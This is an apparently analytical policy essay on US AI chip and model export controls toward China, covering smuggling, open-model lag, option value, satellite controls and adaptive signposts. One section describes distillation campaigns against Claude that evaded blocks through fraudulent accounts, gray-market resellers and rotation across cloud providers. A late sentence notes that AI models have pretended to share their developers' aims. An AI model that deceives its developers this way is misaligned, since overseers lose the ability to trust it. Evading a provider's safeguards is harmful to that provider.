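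Whether it still makes sense to withhold AI once it becomes cheap therefore depends on what a government fears. If it fears one fixed ability, such as help with designing a bioweapon, withholding only gives it time to prepare defenses, and becomes futile when anyone can download a model with that ability. If it fears falling behind its rivals, this year's abilities can still be worth withholding even when last year's are almost free.

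### How many AI chips China makes

IFP expected China's output of AI chips to be 1–2% of American production in 2026, compared with 1–4% in 2025. Estimates for Huawei alone vary widely. According to AI Frontiers, the Trump administration thought the company could make 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while SemiAnalysis put the figure at about 800,000.

That disagreement matters less than it seems, because even 800,000 of Huawei's 910C chips would equal only about 150,000 of Nvidia's B300s, or roughly 2% of what IFP expected American firms to produce in 2026. The 910C, Huawei's best chip at the time, had about three-quarters of the processing power of Nvidia's H200, and it takes about four H200s to equal one B300.

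Huawei's chips also lag behind American ones in quality. The H200 has 50% more memory bandwidth than the 910C, and Huawei's published plans don't include a chip that matches the H200 until the end of 2027. IFP adds that Huawei's software malfunctions often, especially in large clusters, and that Chinese developers still trained their models overwhelmingly on American chips.

Chinese production is growing, though. SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC, China's main contract chipmaker, would make 2.75 times as many processors for Huawei's AI chips in the last quarter of 2026 as in the first. But even if China's total output tripled, it would reach only about 7% of the American figure for 2026.

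High-bandwidth memory may be the tighter limit. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that in November 2026 no Chinese manufacturer was yet making it in volume, and Huawei was shipping its own version without naming a source. *米規制で入手しにくい部品を自前で。ファーウェイ、AI用メモリー「HBM」新設計* (すまほん!!, 2026) reports that Huawei plans to present its own design at an engineering conference in February 2027. A conference paper doesn't show that the design can be manufactured in volume, so a named Chinese supplier delivering this memory in large quantities would be much better evidence that controls had stopped working.

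Prices also suggest scarcity. CNews' *Китай в полтора раза поднял цены на чипы для ИИ* (2026) reports that Chinese firms raised the prices of new AI chips by as much as 50% in two months, and attributes the increase to the rising cost of memory from global manufacturers. The increase shows that Chinese chips were not becoming a cheap commodity, but it doesn't prove that Chinese chipmakers were doing especially badly, because memory was scarce everywhere in 2026.

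A high domestic share of China's AI chip market can mean that denial is working, because any effective ban on imports will raise that share. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reports that the research firm TrendForce expected Chinese chips to take nearly 80% of China's AI server market in 2026 and the foreign share to fall from 34% to 21%. These are shares of sales, which can be much smaller than demand. If Chinese companies want 400 chips and can get only 100, of which 79 are Chinese, domestic suppliers have 79% of the market but meet only about 20% of the demand.

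### How many chips leak through

Smuggling may add more to China's compute than its own factories do. Nanos and colleagues estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. If each chip needs about two kilowatts, including cooling and networking, 1.5 gigawatts would power about 750,000 chips.

Most of the evidence for this figure is private. SemiAnalysis compares the number of chips leaving factories with the number it can find in data centers outside China, and the first number is consistently larger. This method would wrongly count chips in warehouses, or in unreported data centers elsewhere, as being in China.

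The public evidence comes from trade statistics. China reports importing 75 times as much in servers from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending there. Some mismatch is normal, because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it ships them, so a server that travels through Malaysia counts as trade between Taiwan and China only in China's figures. The trade category also includes ordinary servers, which anyone may sell to China, but the machines arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, far too much for ordinary servers. Nanos and colleagues count at least $11 billion of this trade in 2026.

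At $400,000 per eight-chip server, $11 billion buys about 220,000 chips. They would draw around 0.44 gigawatts, less than a third of the claimed total. Some of the rest could come from earlier years and from chips re-exported from the United States, which Nanos and colleagues believe is the largest route. Some of the servers may also have contained H200s that Nvidia sold with a license.

So the trade data make large-scale smuggling very likely but don't confirm the 1.5-gigawatt figure. They also fit IFP's assumption that China smuggles 4% of American output, or about 276,000 B300-equivalents a year. All Chinese chipmakers together produce 167,000 a year.

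Export controls can still withhold a lot of compute even when some chips are smuggled. IFP estimated that America's advantage over China in new compute would be 11 or 12 to 1 with 4% of chips smuggled and no legal exports, but no more than 4 to 1 if Nvidia sold China 26% of its planned output. Smugglers also charge extra and can't offer Nvidia's technical support.

### When chip denial stops paying

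We can estimate how much leakage and domestic production it would take to make chip denial futile. In the worked example used earlier, denial costs 10 whether or not AI is a weapon, and a rival's weapon would cost 90. Let m be the share of China's demand that Chinese factories and smugglers already meet. If the loss that denial averts is proportional to the demand it leaves unmet, then e = 1 − m, and denial stops paying when

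m > 1 − C/(pL).

| Probability that AI is a weapon (p) | Share of demand met at which denial stops paying |
|---|---|
| 15% | 26% |
| 25% | 56% |
| 50% | 78% |
| 100% | 89% |

We can roughly estimate m. According to AI Frontiers, Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than 2 million H200s by April 2026, equivalent to about 500,000 B300s. Adding the 167,000 from Chinese factories and 276,000 from smugglers gives a total demand of 943,000, of which China could already meet 47%. On these numbers, denial is still narrowly worthwhile for a government that puts p at 25%, but not for one that puts it at 15%.

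However, buyers often order more than they need during a shortage. If real demand for the H200 was only half the reported orders, m rises to 64%, and denial is no longer worthwhile at a p of 25%. The formula may also overstate the benefit of denial. A government short of chips can supply its armed forces first, so the chips it is denied might have gone to civilian uses such as shopping assistants. On the other hand, C should fall as Chinese firms take over the market, because American companies will have fewer sales to lose.

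The premium that Chinese buyers pay for smuggled chips would be a useful check on whether chips can still be withheld. If a smuggled Nvidia server costs no more in Shenzhen than a legal one does in Singapore, Chinese buyers face no shortage, and export controls are keeping very little from them. The premium is also easier to observe than total demand, since investigators can ask dealers for a price.

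### How far open-weight models trail

A rival can use an open-weight model as soon as its developer publishes it, so an ability can be withheld only until open models catch up with closed ones. On December 3, 2026, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that a closed American model had reached Kimi's score on an index combining many tests 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

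The 93 days include the 29 since Moonshot published the weights, so Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind at release. Raschka counts only models the public could use, so the true lag behind the best American models is probably longer.

Other measures put open models four to seven months behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used METR's data on the length of tasks models can complete and put the lag at 4.4 months. Mozilla campaigns for open software, but it also cites an average from the research group Epoch AI that is about the same. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer lag for hacking.

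It is less clear that the lag is shrinking. In June, Dborin (*Prediction*, 2026) extended the trend on one popular index and projected that open models would catch up completely on December 3. On that day, Raschka measured a gap of three months on a related index. Dborin himself doubted the forecast, because the average lag over 18 tests had stayed just under five months for about two years.

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that the gap between leading labs and open developers moves in cycles. A leading lab finds a new method and jumps ahead, then other labs work out what it did and catch up. The paper divides the history of language models into three eras and finds that open developers caught up twice as fast in each era as in the one before. Three eras give only two comparisons, so this pattern is not yet a reliable trend.

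### Why catching up is easy

Jake Sullivan, who wanted the largest possible lead when he was national security adviser, and Tal Feldman have since argued that it matters why catching up is easy. If Chinese labs depend on distilling American models, American companies can try to shut them out. If they depend on smuggled chips, better enforcement would slow them down. But if they work out new methods from published research or from using the finished product, export controls can't do much.

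Distillation is common. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold 16 million exchanges with its Claude models (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). By September, it had attributed 151 million exchanges to a single Alibaba operation, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). Alibaba was mainly after Claude's chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers.

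That month, the NSA, CISA and FBI went further in a joint advisory (2026), which calls distillation the core of six Chinese firms' development strategy and says it made their work significantly faster and cheaper. According to the advisory, the firms get around blocks by buying access through gray-market resellers called "transfer stations", spreading requests over several cloud providers, and switching automatically when one route closes.

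Nobody has shown how much of China's progress distillation explains. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither the agencies nor Anthropic measured it. Anthropic also competes with the accused Chinese companies, and the number of exchanges is a poor guide to what a lab learned from them.

The uneven abilities of Chinese models are one clue to whether AI can still be withheld. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3, despite its high place in a popular ranking, scored only 32.2% on a test of exploiting flaws in the Chrome browser, where the top American models averaged 76.2%. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may be the reason. This is plausible because a distilled model learns only from the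 answers the original gives, and American companies block many requests for help with hacking. But Moonshot may simply have spent less effort on hacking.

The same result is mild evidence against theft of model weights, which Wildeford and Delaney think China is very likely capable of. A stolen model would be as good at hacking as the original, so Moonshot was probably not just selling an American model under another name. The result is not evidence about whether Chinese intelligence agencies have stolen weights, because they would be very unlikely to publish a stolen model.

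If distillation were the main reason for the short lag, blocking it should make the lag longer. Some reports from November suggest that the lag had begun to grow. But by Raschka's measure, Moonshot's lag fell from 95 days when it published the weights of Kimi K3 to 64 days with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which came out two months after the agencies' warning. Moonshot could have collected the American models' outputs before the crackdown, so its 2027 releases will be a better test.

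### When a rule on models comes too late

A control on a particular model, or on a level of ability, becomes futile when rivals catch up before it takes effect. American rules have usually been slow. Most companies had four months to comply with the Diffusion Rule, and officials took a year to close the loophole that let Nvidia sell the A800. In hacking, where rivals lag by six or seven months, a rule that takes four months to have an effect would protect two or three months of advantage.

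By this standard, controls written in response to one new model are already close to futile for general abilities. The government can act faster. Its June 2026 order on two of Anthropic's models applied at once, but that speed made the order so disruptive that officials withdrew it within the month. A standing rule would avoid the delay by covering each new model from the day of its release, but it couldn't bind a Chinese developer that reached the same level and published the weights.

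Chip controls can still be useful when the lag in models is short, because anyone who wants to run a copied model for millions of users needs the chips.

### Who pays for cheap models

The best open models in 2026 were good enough for paid work. Cloutier and colleagues say nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for anything economically valuable, whereas Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the programming tasks that made Anthropic's fortune. By August, Fireworks, an American company that runs open models for customers, was processing over 40 trillion tokens (pieces of text) a day, twice as many as OpenAI's API had handled at the end of March. These figures come from different months and don't show which countries' models the customers chose. But as long as American open models trail Chinese ones by three months, a customer who wants the best open model has to pick a Chinese one.

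In September, according to Mozilla, the best open model scored three points below the closed leader on a common index and cost 60% as much, a smaller price gap than one might expect. Near-frontier ability was therefore still expensive, even though the price of any fixed level of ability was falling several-fold a year.

A low price may also reflect a subsidy, from the Chinese government or from investors who want market share. The price could then rise once American competitors had left the market, and a government that had abandoned its controls because AI looked like a commodity would have misread the evidence. Open weights make this easier to check, because any company can run the model and charge for it. If several unrelated hosts in different countries all charge little and still make a profit, the model is cheap to run. But their prices don't have to cover the cost of training it. If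 the lab distilled an American model, the American developer also paid for some of that training, and the lab's later models may not be as cheap if it can no longer distill American models.

If a customer can download a rival's model and do the same job with it at a similar price, that is a reasonable sign that withholding models from partners is futile. Many customers with routine tasks could already do this in 2026. Mozilla found that downloadable and closed models could both handle tasks that take a person less than eight hours, but that closed models kept an advantage on longer ones. Restricting sales of ordinary chatbots to Indonesia, for example, would therefore lose American companies business and keep very little from anyone.

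### Whether controls create their own competitors

Nvidia has long argued that export controls create the competition they are meant to prevent. Huawei gains a protected market, and customers who can't buy Nvidia's chips find and fix the faults in Huawei's software. Those customers also stop writing programs for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, which had given them a strong reason to keep buying Nvidia's chips.

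*U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors* (Castellano, 2026) argues to investors that Chinese chipmakers can gain from the controls. It cites a Reuters report that Chinese customers were interested in more than six million Nvidia graphics cards, worth nearly $70 billion. It also cites a 44% fall in Nvidia's shipments to China. In its scenario, Chinese firms ship nine to ten million AI chips a year by 2030.

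The $70 billion for six million cards reflects interest rather than orders, and it works out to under $12,000 a card, so most of them can't have been top AI chips. The 2030 figure counts units regardless of quality and depends on factories that China may not be able to equip. Still, TrendForce's estimates support the general direction. Huawei, Cambricon and other Chinese chip suppliers were on course to raise their share of the domestic market from 46% to 56% in one year, and Chinese internet companies' in-house chips were growing too.

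The main objection is that Chinese chipmakers lack factories and memory, not customers. IFP argues that they already sell everything they can make, so American sales would add to China's compute without taking business from Huawei. It also argues that Beijing would protect its chipmakers by requiring some buyers to use domestic chips. China's efforts to keep out the H20 and H200 after Washington allowed their sale suggest that IFP is right about Beijing. Those efforts also prevented us from testing whether Huawei and SMIC would cut back their plans if Chinese companies bought American chips freely for a year.

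A ban on chips gives Huawei more customers, while a ban on chipmaking machines limits how many chips it can make for them, so Nvidia's argument is much stronger against a policy that blocks chips but allows the machines. The argument will also get stronger if Chinese factories overcome their shortages, because the kind of sale that adds to China's compute today could instead replace a Huawei chip in 2030.

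The argument about competitors therefore depends largely on timing. Suppose withholding chips halves the compute China can add over the next five years but lets China do without American chips in 2031 instead of 2034. Someone who expects AI to become decisive by 2028 should accept that trade-off, since a stronger Huawei in 2031 would come too late to matter. For someone who expects AI's benefits to arrive over decades, the United States would permanently give up a large market for a delay of little use.

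## Which mistakes can be undone

Suppliers can take back some kinds of access to AI quite easily, and lifting a ban doesn't always bring the customers back. Supporters of denial often say instead that nobody can recall chips or models after selling them, whereas a government can lift a ban whenever it likes. If that were so, a government unsure whether AI is a weapon should withhold it until the evidence improves.

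### The value of waiting

Economists first worked out the value of waiting by studying decisions about wilderness. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop land when the benefits are uncertain and development is irreversible. An owner who builds now can't restore the wilderness later, but waiting a year leaves time to learn more about what it is worth and still build. Waiting therefore has a value, called option value. Claude Henry made the same point that year, and Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied it to companies in *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994). A company that builds a factory gives up the chance to see where prices go first, and should count the value of that chance as part of the factory's cost.

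Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, shows that the two theories are mathematically equivalent. In both,

option value = average result of choosing after learning − best average result of choosing now.

Leaving aside any harm from delay, the value of waiting to learn more can't be negative, because officials who learn more can always make the choice they would have made anyway. This value doesn't depend on a dislike of risk, but waiting gains officials nothing if they will learn nothing new.

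Suppose there is an 80% chance that AI is a general-purpose technology and a 20% chance that it is a weapon. Selling chips to a rival yields +20 in the first case and −60 in the second. The expected value of selling now is 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 60 = +4, so a government that had to decide today would sell.

Now suppose that a year of evidence would settle the question, and that waiting costs 5 in lost business if AI turns out to be safe to sell. If the government waits, it gets +15 in the good case and zero in the bad one, an average of 0.8 × 15 = +12. Waiting avoids an average loss of 12 at an average cost of 4, for a net gain of 8.

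Waiting can also do lasting harm, for instance if customers switch to another supplier and stay there. If delay reduces the payoff in the good case by a total of D, waiting yields 0.8 × (20 − D) on average. When D is 15, this equals +4, the same as selling now. So if each year of waiting reduces the payoff by 5 and the evidence takes three years to arrive, the government gains nothing by waiting for it.

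Evidence is rarely conclusive. Suppose the year brings only an imperfect sign, such as a jump in the speed of AI research that appears in 80% of weapon cases and 20% of the others. The government sells if it sees no jump. It sells correctly in 64% of all cases, gaining 15, and sells a weapon by mistake in 4%, losing 60. Waiting then gains 7.2 on average, and it stops being worthwhile when D reaches 10 instead of 15.

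The example has so far treated a sale as completely permanent. Let r be the share of the loss that a supplier could still prevent by cutting the rival off after a year, once conclusive evidence had arrived. Selling now then averages 4 + 12r, which beats waiting if

r > 1 − D/15.

With D at 5, r has to exceed two-thirds, so a government should supply now if it could still prevent most of the harm a year later. Otherwise it should wait.

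Option value isn't always large. OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* describes a study of Costa Rican forests, which found that uncertainty justified more conservation but that estimating the forests' ordinary benefits correctly mattered much more. Similarly, a better estimate of how much damage a rival could do with AI might improve policy more than an elaborate calculation of option value.

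### How far a supplier can undo each kind of access

The table runs from the hardest kind of access to take back to the easiest.

| Kind of access | What the supplier can take back | What the recipient keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing model weights | Nothing | The model, permanently |
| Selling chips | Future chips, technical support and software updates | The chips, for as long as they work |
| Building data centers abroad | Future chips, and access for particular tenants | The buildings and power supply, plus the chips if the host seizes them |
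| Renting out cloud compute | The computing power | Any models already trained on it |
| Licensing a hosted model | All further use of the model | Answers already collected, including any useful for distillation |

Publishing weights is the only one of these acts that is wholly permanent, but it can matter less over time. An open-weight model soon falls behind the frontier, so a rival keeps the model's abilities without gaining a lasting advantage. But if the model can help someone make a bioweapon, it remains dangerous even after better models exist.

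Data centers abroad are easier to control than chips sold outright, at least if an American company runs them. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* cites projections that Malaysia's data center capacity would grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3.5 gigawatts by 2027, with ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company, leasing 628 megawatts. Under the November 2026 rule on remote access, Washington can end such a lease by refusing a license, without anyone having to move a chip. But Malaysia could be left with buildings it can't fill, so a decision the supplier can easily reverse may still be expensive for its partner.

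Ending a cloud lease takes away the chips a company uses to serve its customers, but it doesn't take back the weights of a model the company has already trained on them and downloaded. A government worried about mistakes it can't undo should therefore be stricter about cloud rentals for training than for inference.

A hosted model is the easiest to take back. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) points out that a provider can monitor, alter, limit or revoke access after the customer has started using it. The June 2026 order against foreign use of two Anthropic models lasted only 18 days, after which foreign customers could use them again. The article also warns that each cutoff gives allies another reason to find a substitute. A government can revoke access quickly, but it probably can't do so often.

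Revoking access also works only if officials notice the danger in time. If a rival can use a hosted model to find a flaw in a military network within a week, r is close to zero for that use, no matter how quickly the provider can close the account.

### How long a sold chip stays useful

Estimates of a chip's useful life vary because they measure different things. Fortune (2026) estimates that AI hardware loses its economic value in about three years, although the big cloud companies spread its cost over five or six. In that analysis, an H100 earned a profit of $36,000 in its second year and lost more than $4,400 in its fourth.

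Chips remain usable well after that. David Bader, an expert quoted in *The big wrinkle in the multitrillion-dollar AI buildout* (2025), thinks they can train models for 18 to 24 months and then run inference for about five more years. Ornn Compute's *On GPU Depreciation* reports that Microsoft's cloud business retired some older Nvidia chips seven to nine years after their launch. According to the engineer Sean Goedecke, Amazon's cloud chief said in February 2026 that the company had never retired a server with A100s. Nvidia introduced the A100 in 2020.

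The three-year estimate is probably too short for China. An American company replaces a working chip when a newer one does the same job more cheaply. A Chinese company that can't buy the newer chip has good reason to keep the old one running, so export controls make the chips already in China more valuable.

DeepSeek is the best-known example. Gregory Allen told Congress that Nvidia designed the H800, a slower version of the H100, to comply with the October 2022 controls. BIS banned the H800 a year later. DeepSeek still trained V3 on H800s and released it in December 2024, more than a year after the ban. According to AI Frontiers, DeepSeek's 2025 models probably also relied partly on chips imported before the 2023 rules.

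Old imports don't explain all of China's progress, though. Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026) quotes an American official who said DeepSeek had trained its next model on banned Blackwell chips. If that is right, DeepSeek still wanted newer chips for its best models, which fits Bader's estimate that a chip is useful for training for about two years.

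Even if old chips keep working, they soon make up a small part of a country's total compute. Suppose one sale provides 30% of China's compute, and China's total then doubles every year. The chips from that sale would make up 15% of the total after one year and less than 4% after three. A single sale therefore matters mostly in its first two or three years, although what developers learn by using the chips can help them for longer.

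Suppliers may eventually be able to take back more. Nvidia was developing a way to track the location of Blackwell and later chips, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training*. Tracking would help investigators find a smuggled chip but wouldn't disable it. A remote off switch would make a sale much easier to reverse. But China's regulator was already questioning Nvidia about such switches in 2025, and Beijing would presumably tell companies not to buy chips that had one.

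### What withholding can make permanent

Washington lifted the H20 ban after three months, but that did not reverse its effects. Nvidia had already taken its write-off, and Beijing went on to discourage companies from buying the chip.

Partners can turn elsewhere too. CSIS thought countries in the Diffusion Rule's middle tier might build their own modest AI industry, as a "Third Way" between the United States and China. They might also adopt open-weight models, which the rule left uncontrolled and which China was supplying. The United States withdrew the rule after four months, too soon to tell whether they would do either. Once a country has trained its engineers on another system, though, it has little reason to switch back just because the United States has changed its policy.

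Denial can also use up leverage. An article from CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, argued that the October 2022 controls were a mistake because a China dependent on American chips would be vulnerable to a later cutoff, while a China already cut off would learn to make its own. This option-value argument for selling assumes that China would stay dependent, which Beijing's treatment of the H20 makes doubtful. But the controls haven't yet used up all of Washington's leverage. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* projects that, even on generous assumptions, the total computing power of Huawei's output will fall from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2% in 2027.

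Partners may forgive export controls more readily than customers return to an old supplier. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) studies CoCom, through which the United States and its allies restricted exports to the Soviet bloc during the Cold War. CoCom caused serious quarrels among the allies and still didn't keep key technologies from the Soviet Union, but the alliances survived.

CEPA's *H200 A Perspective on Export Control Failures* blames tighter controls in the 1980s for driving American machine tool companies out of business and leaving the United States dependent on foreign suppliers, including China. The controls probably deserve less blame than that, since Japanese companies were already beating American ones with cheaper computer-controlled machines. The satellite industry has better data for separating the effect of controls from other causes.

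### The satellite controls of 1999

The United States began regulating commercial satellites as weapons in 1976 and moved them to looser Commerce Department rules in 1996. The same year, a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite failed at launch. Two American companies, Loral and Hughes, allegedly helped Chinese engineers find the causes of that failure and an earlier one, which raised fears that the companies had also helped China's missile program. Congress responded by putting satellites back under the arms rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), starting in 1999. These rules covered sales to allies as well as to China.

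American manufacturers' share of world satellite manufacturing revenue then fell from 63% in 1996–1998 to 42% in 2002–2006, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007). Their average yearly revenue fell from $6.6 billion to $4.2 billion. European companies advertised "ITAR-free" satellites. In 2001, the Los Angeles Times' *Satellite-Export Curbs Hurting U.S. Makers, Study Says* reported fears that the American industry could lose its lead permanently. Analysts in Via Satellite's *Recovering from ITAR Possibly Tough for U.S. Satellite Industry* (2011) still thought it might never regain its old position.

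*The Myth of "ITAR-Free"* (Hoffner 2020) shows that the American share was already returning to its earlier level by 2009 and reached a record 69% in 2013, a year before the government loosened the controls. By 2013, European companies had almost stopped selling ITAR-free satellites. The most profitable model had never really been ITAR-free, because some of its American suppliers had neglected to get export licenses.

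Estimates of how much of the temporary loss the controls caused vary widely. Companies told the Air Force study that ITAR had cost them $2.35 billion in foreign sales over four years, or about $590 million a year, which is roughly a quarter of the $2.4 billion fall in yearly revenue. The Aerospace Industries Association (AIA), which represents the manufacturers, put the loss at $20.8 billion between 1999 and 2009, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *AIA*. That is nearly $2 billion a year, which would be about four-fifths of the fall.

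The lower estimate is probably closer, because several other things happened at once:

- American companies had built large groups of low-orbit satellites in the late 1990s, which inflated their earlier share. Among all commercial communications satellites launched, the American share fell by 19 percentage points. Among those in the higher geosynchronous orbit, it fell by only 10.
- Two big American satellite operators, Iridium and Globalstar, went bankrupt around this time, and the dot-com crash and the 2001 recession hurt the whole telecoms industry.
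- Europe and China were developing their own space industries anyway.
- Manufacturers record revenue at launch, often at least three years after the order, so much of the early decline came from orders that customers had placed before the rules changed.

Still, a quarter is only a rough figure. The estimate of lost sales came from companies with an interest in looser rules, and it covers more than satellites. But it may leave out foreign buyers who never asked an American company for a price.

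Some damage lasted longer among companies that made parts. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry "Deep Dive" Assessment* (2014), companies reported losing between $988 million and $2 billion in sales from 2009 to 2012, when the industry's overall share was already recovering. Of the companies surveyed, 128 said export controls had helped create foreign competitors. One said its European customers had local suppliers design substitutes for its parts, which those suppliers then also sold in the United States. Another had licensed its technology abroad to survive and expected this to create new competitors.

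American manufacturers also lost the Chinese market. The Space Review found that after the change in policy, no Chinese operator chose a satellite subject to American export rules. When the government loosened the rules in 2014, it kept the ban on sales to China. CSET's *Decoupling in Strategic Technologies* concludes that the controls slowed rivals but did not stop them, and lost much of their effect as satellite technology became widely available.

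### Comparing the two mistakes

A decision to withhold a model's weights can be reversed later, but publishing them can't be undone. For hosted models, nearly the opposite is true, because a provider can end access in a day, while a customer who leaves because of a ban may stay away for years. Rented compute and American-run data centers abroad fall in between, since the supplier can stop further use but can't recover a model that the tenant has already trained and taken away.

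Which mistake is harder to undo, selling chips or withholding them, depends on whether we measure how long the harm lasts or how bad it could get. A chip sold today is probably useful for frontier training for about two years and for inference for perhaps five more. By comparison, American satellite manufacturers needed 10 to 14 years to recover their market share. The harm from withholding chips could easily last longer than the harm from selling them.

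But if AI is a weapon, a rival might do irreparable harm with those chips within two years, whereas losing a market mostly means losing money and influence. The best argument for withholding chips is therefore how bad the worst outcome could be. The fact that a sale is permanent adds less to that argument than people tend to assume. The economist Charles Sims notes that in environmental policy, sunk costs and political inflexibility often matter more than irreversible damage to nature, but nobody has shown which matters more for AI.

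Nvidia might win back customers faster than the satellite makers did. Countries are adding compute so quickly that much of what they own is only a year or two old, so suppliers often get another chance to compete. But a customer that has rewritten its software for Huawei's chips has a reason to stay with Huawei that satellite buyers didn't have.

The effects of a ban also become harder to undo the longer it lasts. In its first few months, a ban mostly delays purchases. After several years, a rival may have built factories and trained thousands of engineers, and lifting the ban won't make it close the factories. A government that withholds chips while it waits for evidence should therefore know what evidence it expects and roughly when, since the harm from waiting keeps growing even if officials learn nothing.

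## Signposts agreed in advance and plans that adapt

A government waiting for evidence can decide beforehand what to look for and what to do if it finds it. Planners call an indicator chosen this way a signpost. Signposts are useful here because officials only have to agree on what evidence would convince them, which is hard but easier than agreeing now on whether AI is a weapon.

### Planning around assumptions

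RAND developed one of the best-known methods for the US Army around the end of the Cold War, when extrapolating from trends had become unreliable. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, start from an existing plan and work through five steps:

1. List the assumptions that the plan depends on.
2. Work out which of them could fail within the planning period.
3. Choose signposts that would show an assumption becoming more or less likely to fail.
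4. Find "shaping" actions that make a failure less likely, or more likely if it would be welcome.
5. Find "hedging" actions that prepare for the failure anyway.

American chip controls, for example, assume that China can't make high-bandwidth memory in large quantities. That assumption could fail within a few years, and the signpost would be a named Chinese supplier of the memory. Tightening controls on the machines that make the memory would be a shaping action, and securing military networks against Chinese AI would be a hedging action.

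Signposts have to be unambiguous and hard to fake, and making them unambiguous is usually harder. The Army assumed that the United States would go on policing the world. Dewar and colleagues considered whether United Nations peacekeeping would show that this was changing, and decided that even seven UN interventions in a row wouldn't settle it. Planners at the oil company Shell found a clearer signpost. They worried that Soviet reform would open Europe to cheap Soviet gas, so they identified in advance the people who might lead reform, including Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan. In 1985 Gorbachev brought Aganbegyan to Moscow as his adviser. "China is catching up" is ambiguous in the same way as the UN interventions, while the memory supplier is a more specific signpost, more like Shell's.

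RAND also found a way to stop experts from just extending current trends. It told 16 of them to imagine waking up after 30 years and having to guess the Army's job after asking only ten yes-or-no questions. Officials could try the same exercise with AI. If nobody would use one of their ten questions about 2030 to ask about a particular benchmark, that benchmark probably shouldn't be a signpost.

Warren Walker and colleagues built on this method in adaptive policymaking, which attaches a trigger and a response to each signpost. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) describes four kinds of response. A defensive action protects the plan without changing it, as when BIS closed the gap that let Nvidia sell the A800. A corrective action adjusts the plan, and a capitalizing action exploits an opportunity. The fourth response is reassessment, in which the government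 reconsiders the whole plan because its main assumptions have clearly failed.

Haasnoot and colleagues combine this with adaptive pathways. For each policy, planners estimate when it will stop meeting its goal and which policies could replace it. The result looks like a metro map, with stations where one can change lines and others where the line ends. The dates can be approximate, for instance 50 years on average, 40 at the earliest and 60 at the latest. For AI, such a map would mainly help show which choices, such as publishing model weights, close off others.

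There is little evidence that these methods produce better plans. Dewar and colleagues admit that only a competing plan, run in parallel, could prove that they do. The next best evidence comes from a plan that has been in use for a while.

### The Thames Barrier

London relies on the Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates, to keep out storm surges. As the sea rises, operators have to close it more often, and beyond about 50 closures a year they wouldn't have enough time to maintain it.

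The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100 Plan* (2014) divides work on flood defenses into stages and tracks ten indicators, from sea level and barrier closures to public attitudes toward flooding. The faster these change, the sooner the next stage begins. The plan rejects building one huge set of new defenses at the start as expensive, bad for the environment and likely to leave a "white elephant" if the sea rises slowly. It assumes 90 centimeters of sea-level rise by 2100 but can cope with up to 2.7 meters, according to the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016).

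Some of the thresholds are exact. *An adaptation pathway in action* (2021) gives one for raising defenses downstream, which is reached when the water level with a one-in-1,000 chance of occurring in any year exceeds 5.24 meters at Southend.

The closure limit shows how such a plan adapts. Brand and Haigh's *Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool* describes a model that simulates future closures from sea level, tidal cycles, storm surges and forecast accuracy. Its results led the Environment Agency to move the deadline for raising London's defenses from 2065 to 2050. The limit stayed at 50, but officials now expected to reach it sooner. Reviews can also find that a problem is smaller than it seemed. The Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* lowered the projected loss of tidal habitat from 1,200 hectares to 598.

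AI is a much harder case than sea level rise because its developers can lobby, hide their progress and change course in response to the plan. It also leaves less time to respond, whereas engineers have decades to prepare for rising seas and the Agency can check its indicators every five years.

### Why commit in advance

Nvidia's chief executive met Trump days before the administration allowed the company to resume selling its H20 chip in China. A company with billions of dollars at stake will lobby, but it has less influence if officials set the terms before anyone knows whom they will hurt.

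Written triggers also make it harder to justify a policy after the fact, whatever the result. Supporters of chip controls can say the controls are working if Chinese models fall behind, and that they are too loose if Chinese models catch up. They can't make both arguments if they had to write down beforehand what failure would look like.

Standards also drift as people get used to things. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* argues that AI models have already done, or nearly done, things that in 2020 would have seemed like good reasons to pause, such as pretending to share their developers' aims. This is only moderate evidence of drift, because the list was written after the events and nobody knows what people would have written in 2020.

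Finally, a trigger lets other countries know what to expect. If a partner knows what would end its access to chips, it can avoid doing it. A rival has less reason to fear permanent defeat if it knows where controls will stop and believes they will stop there.

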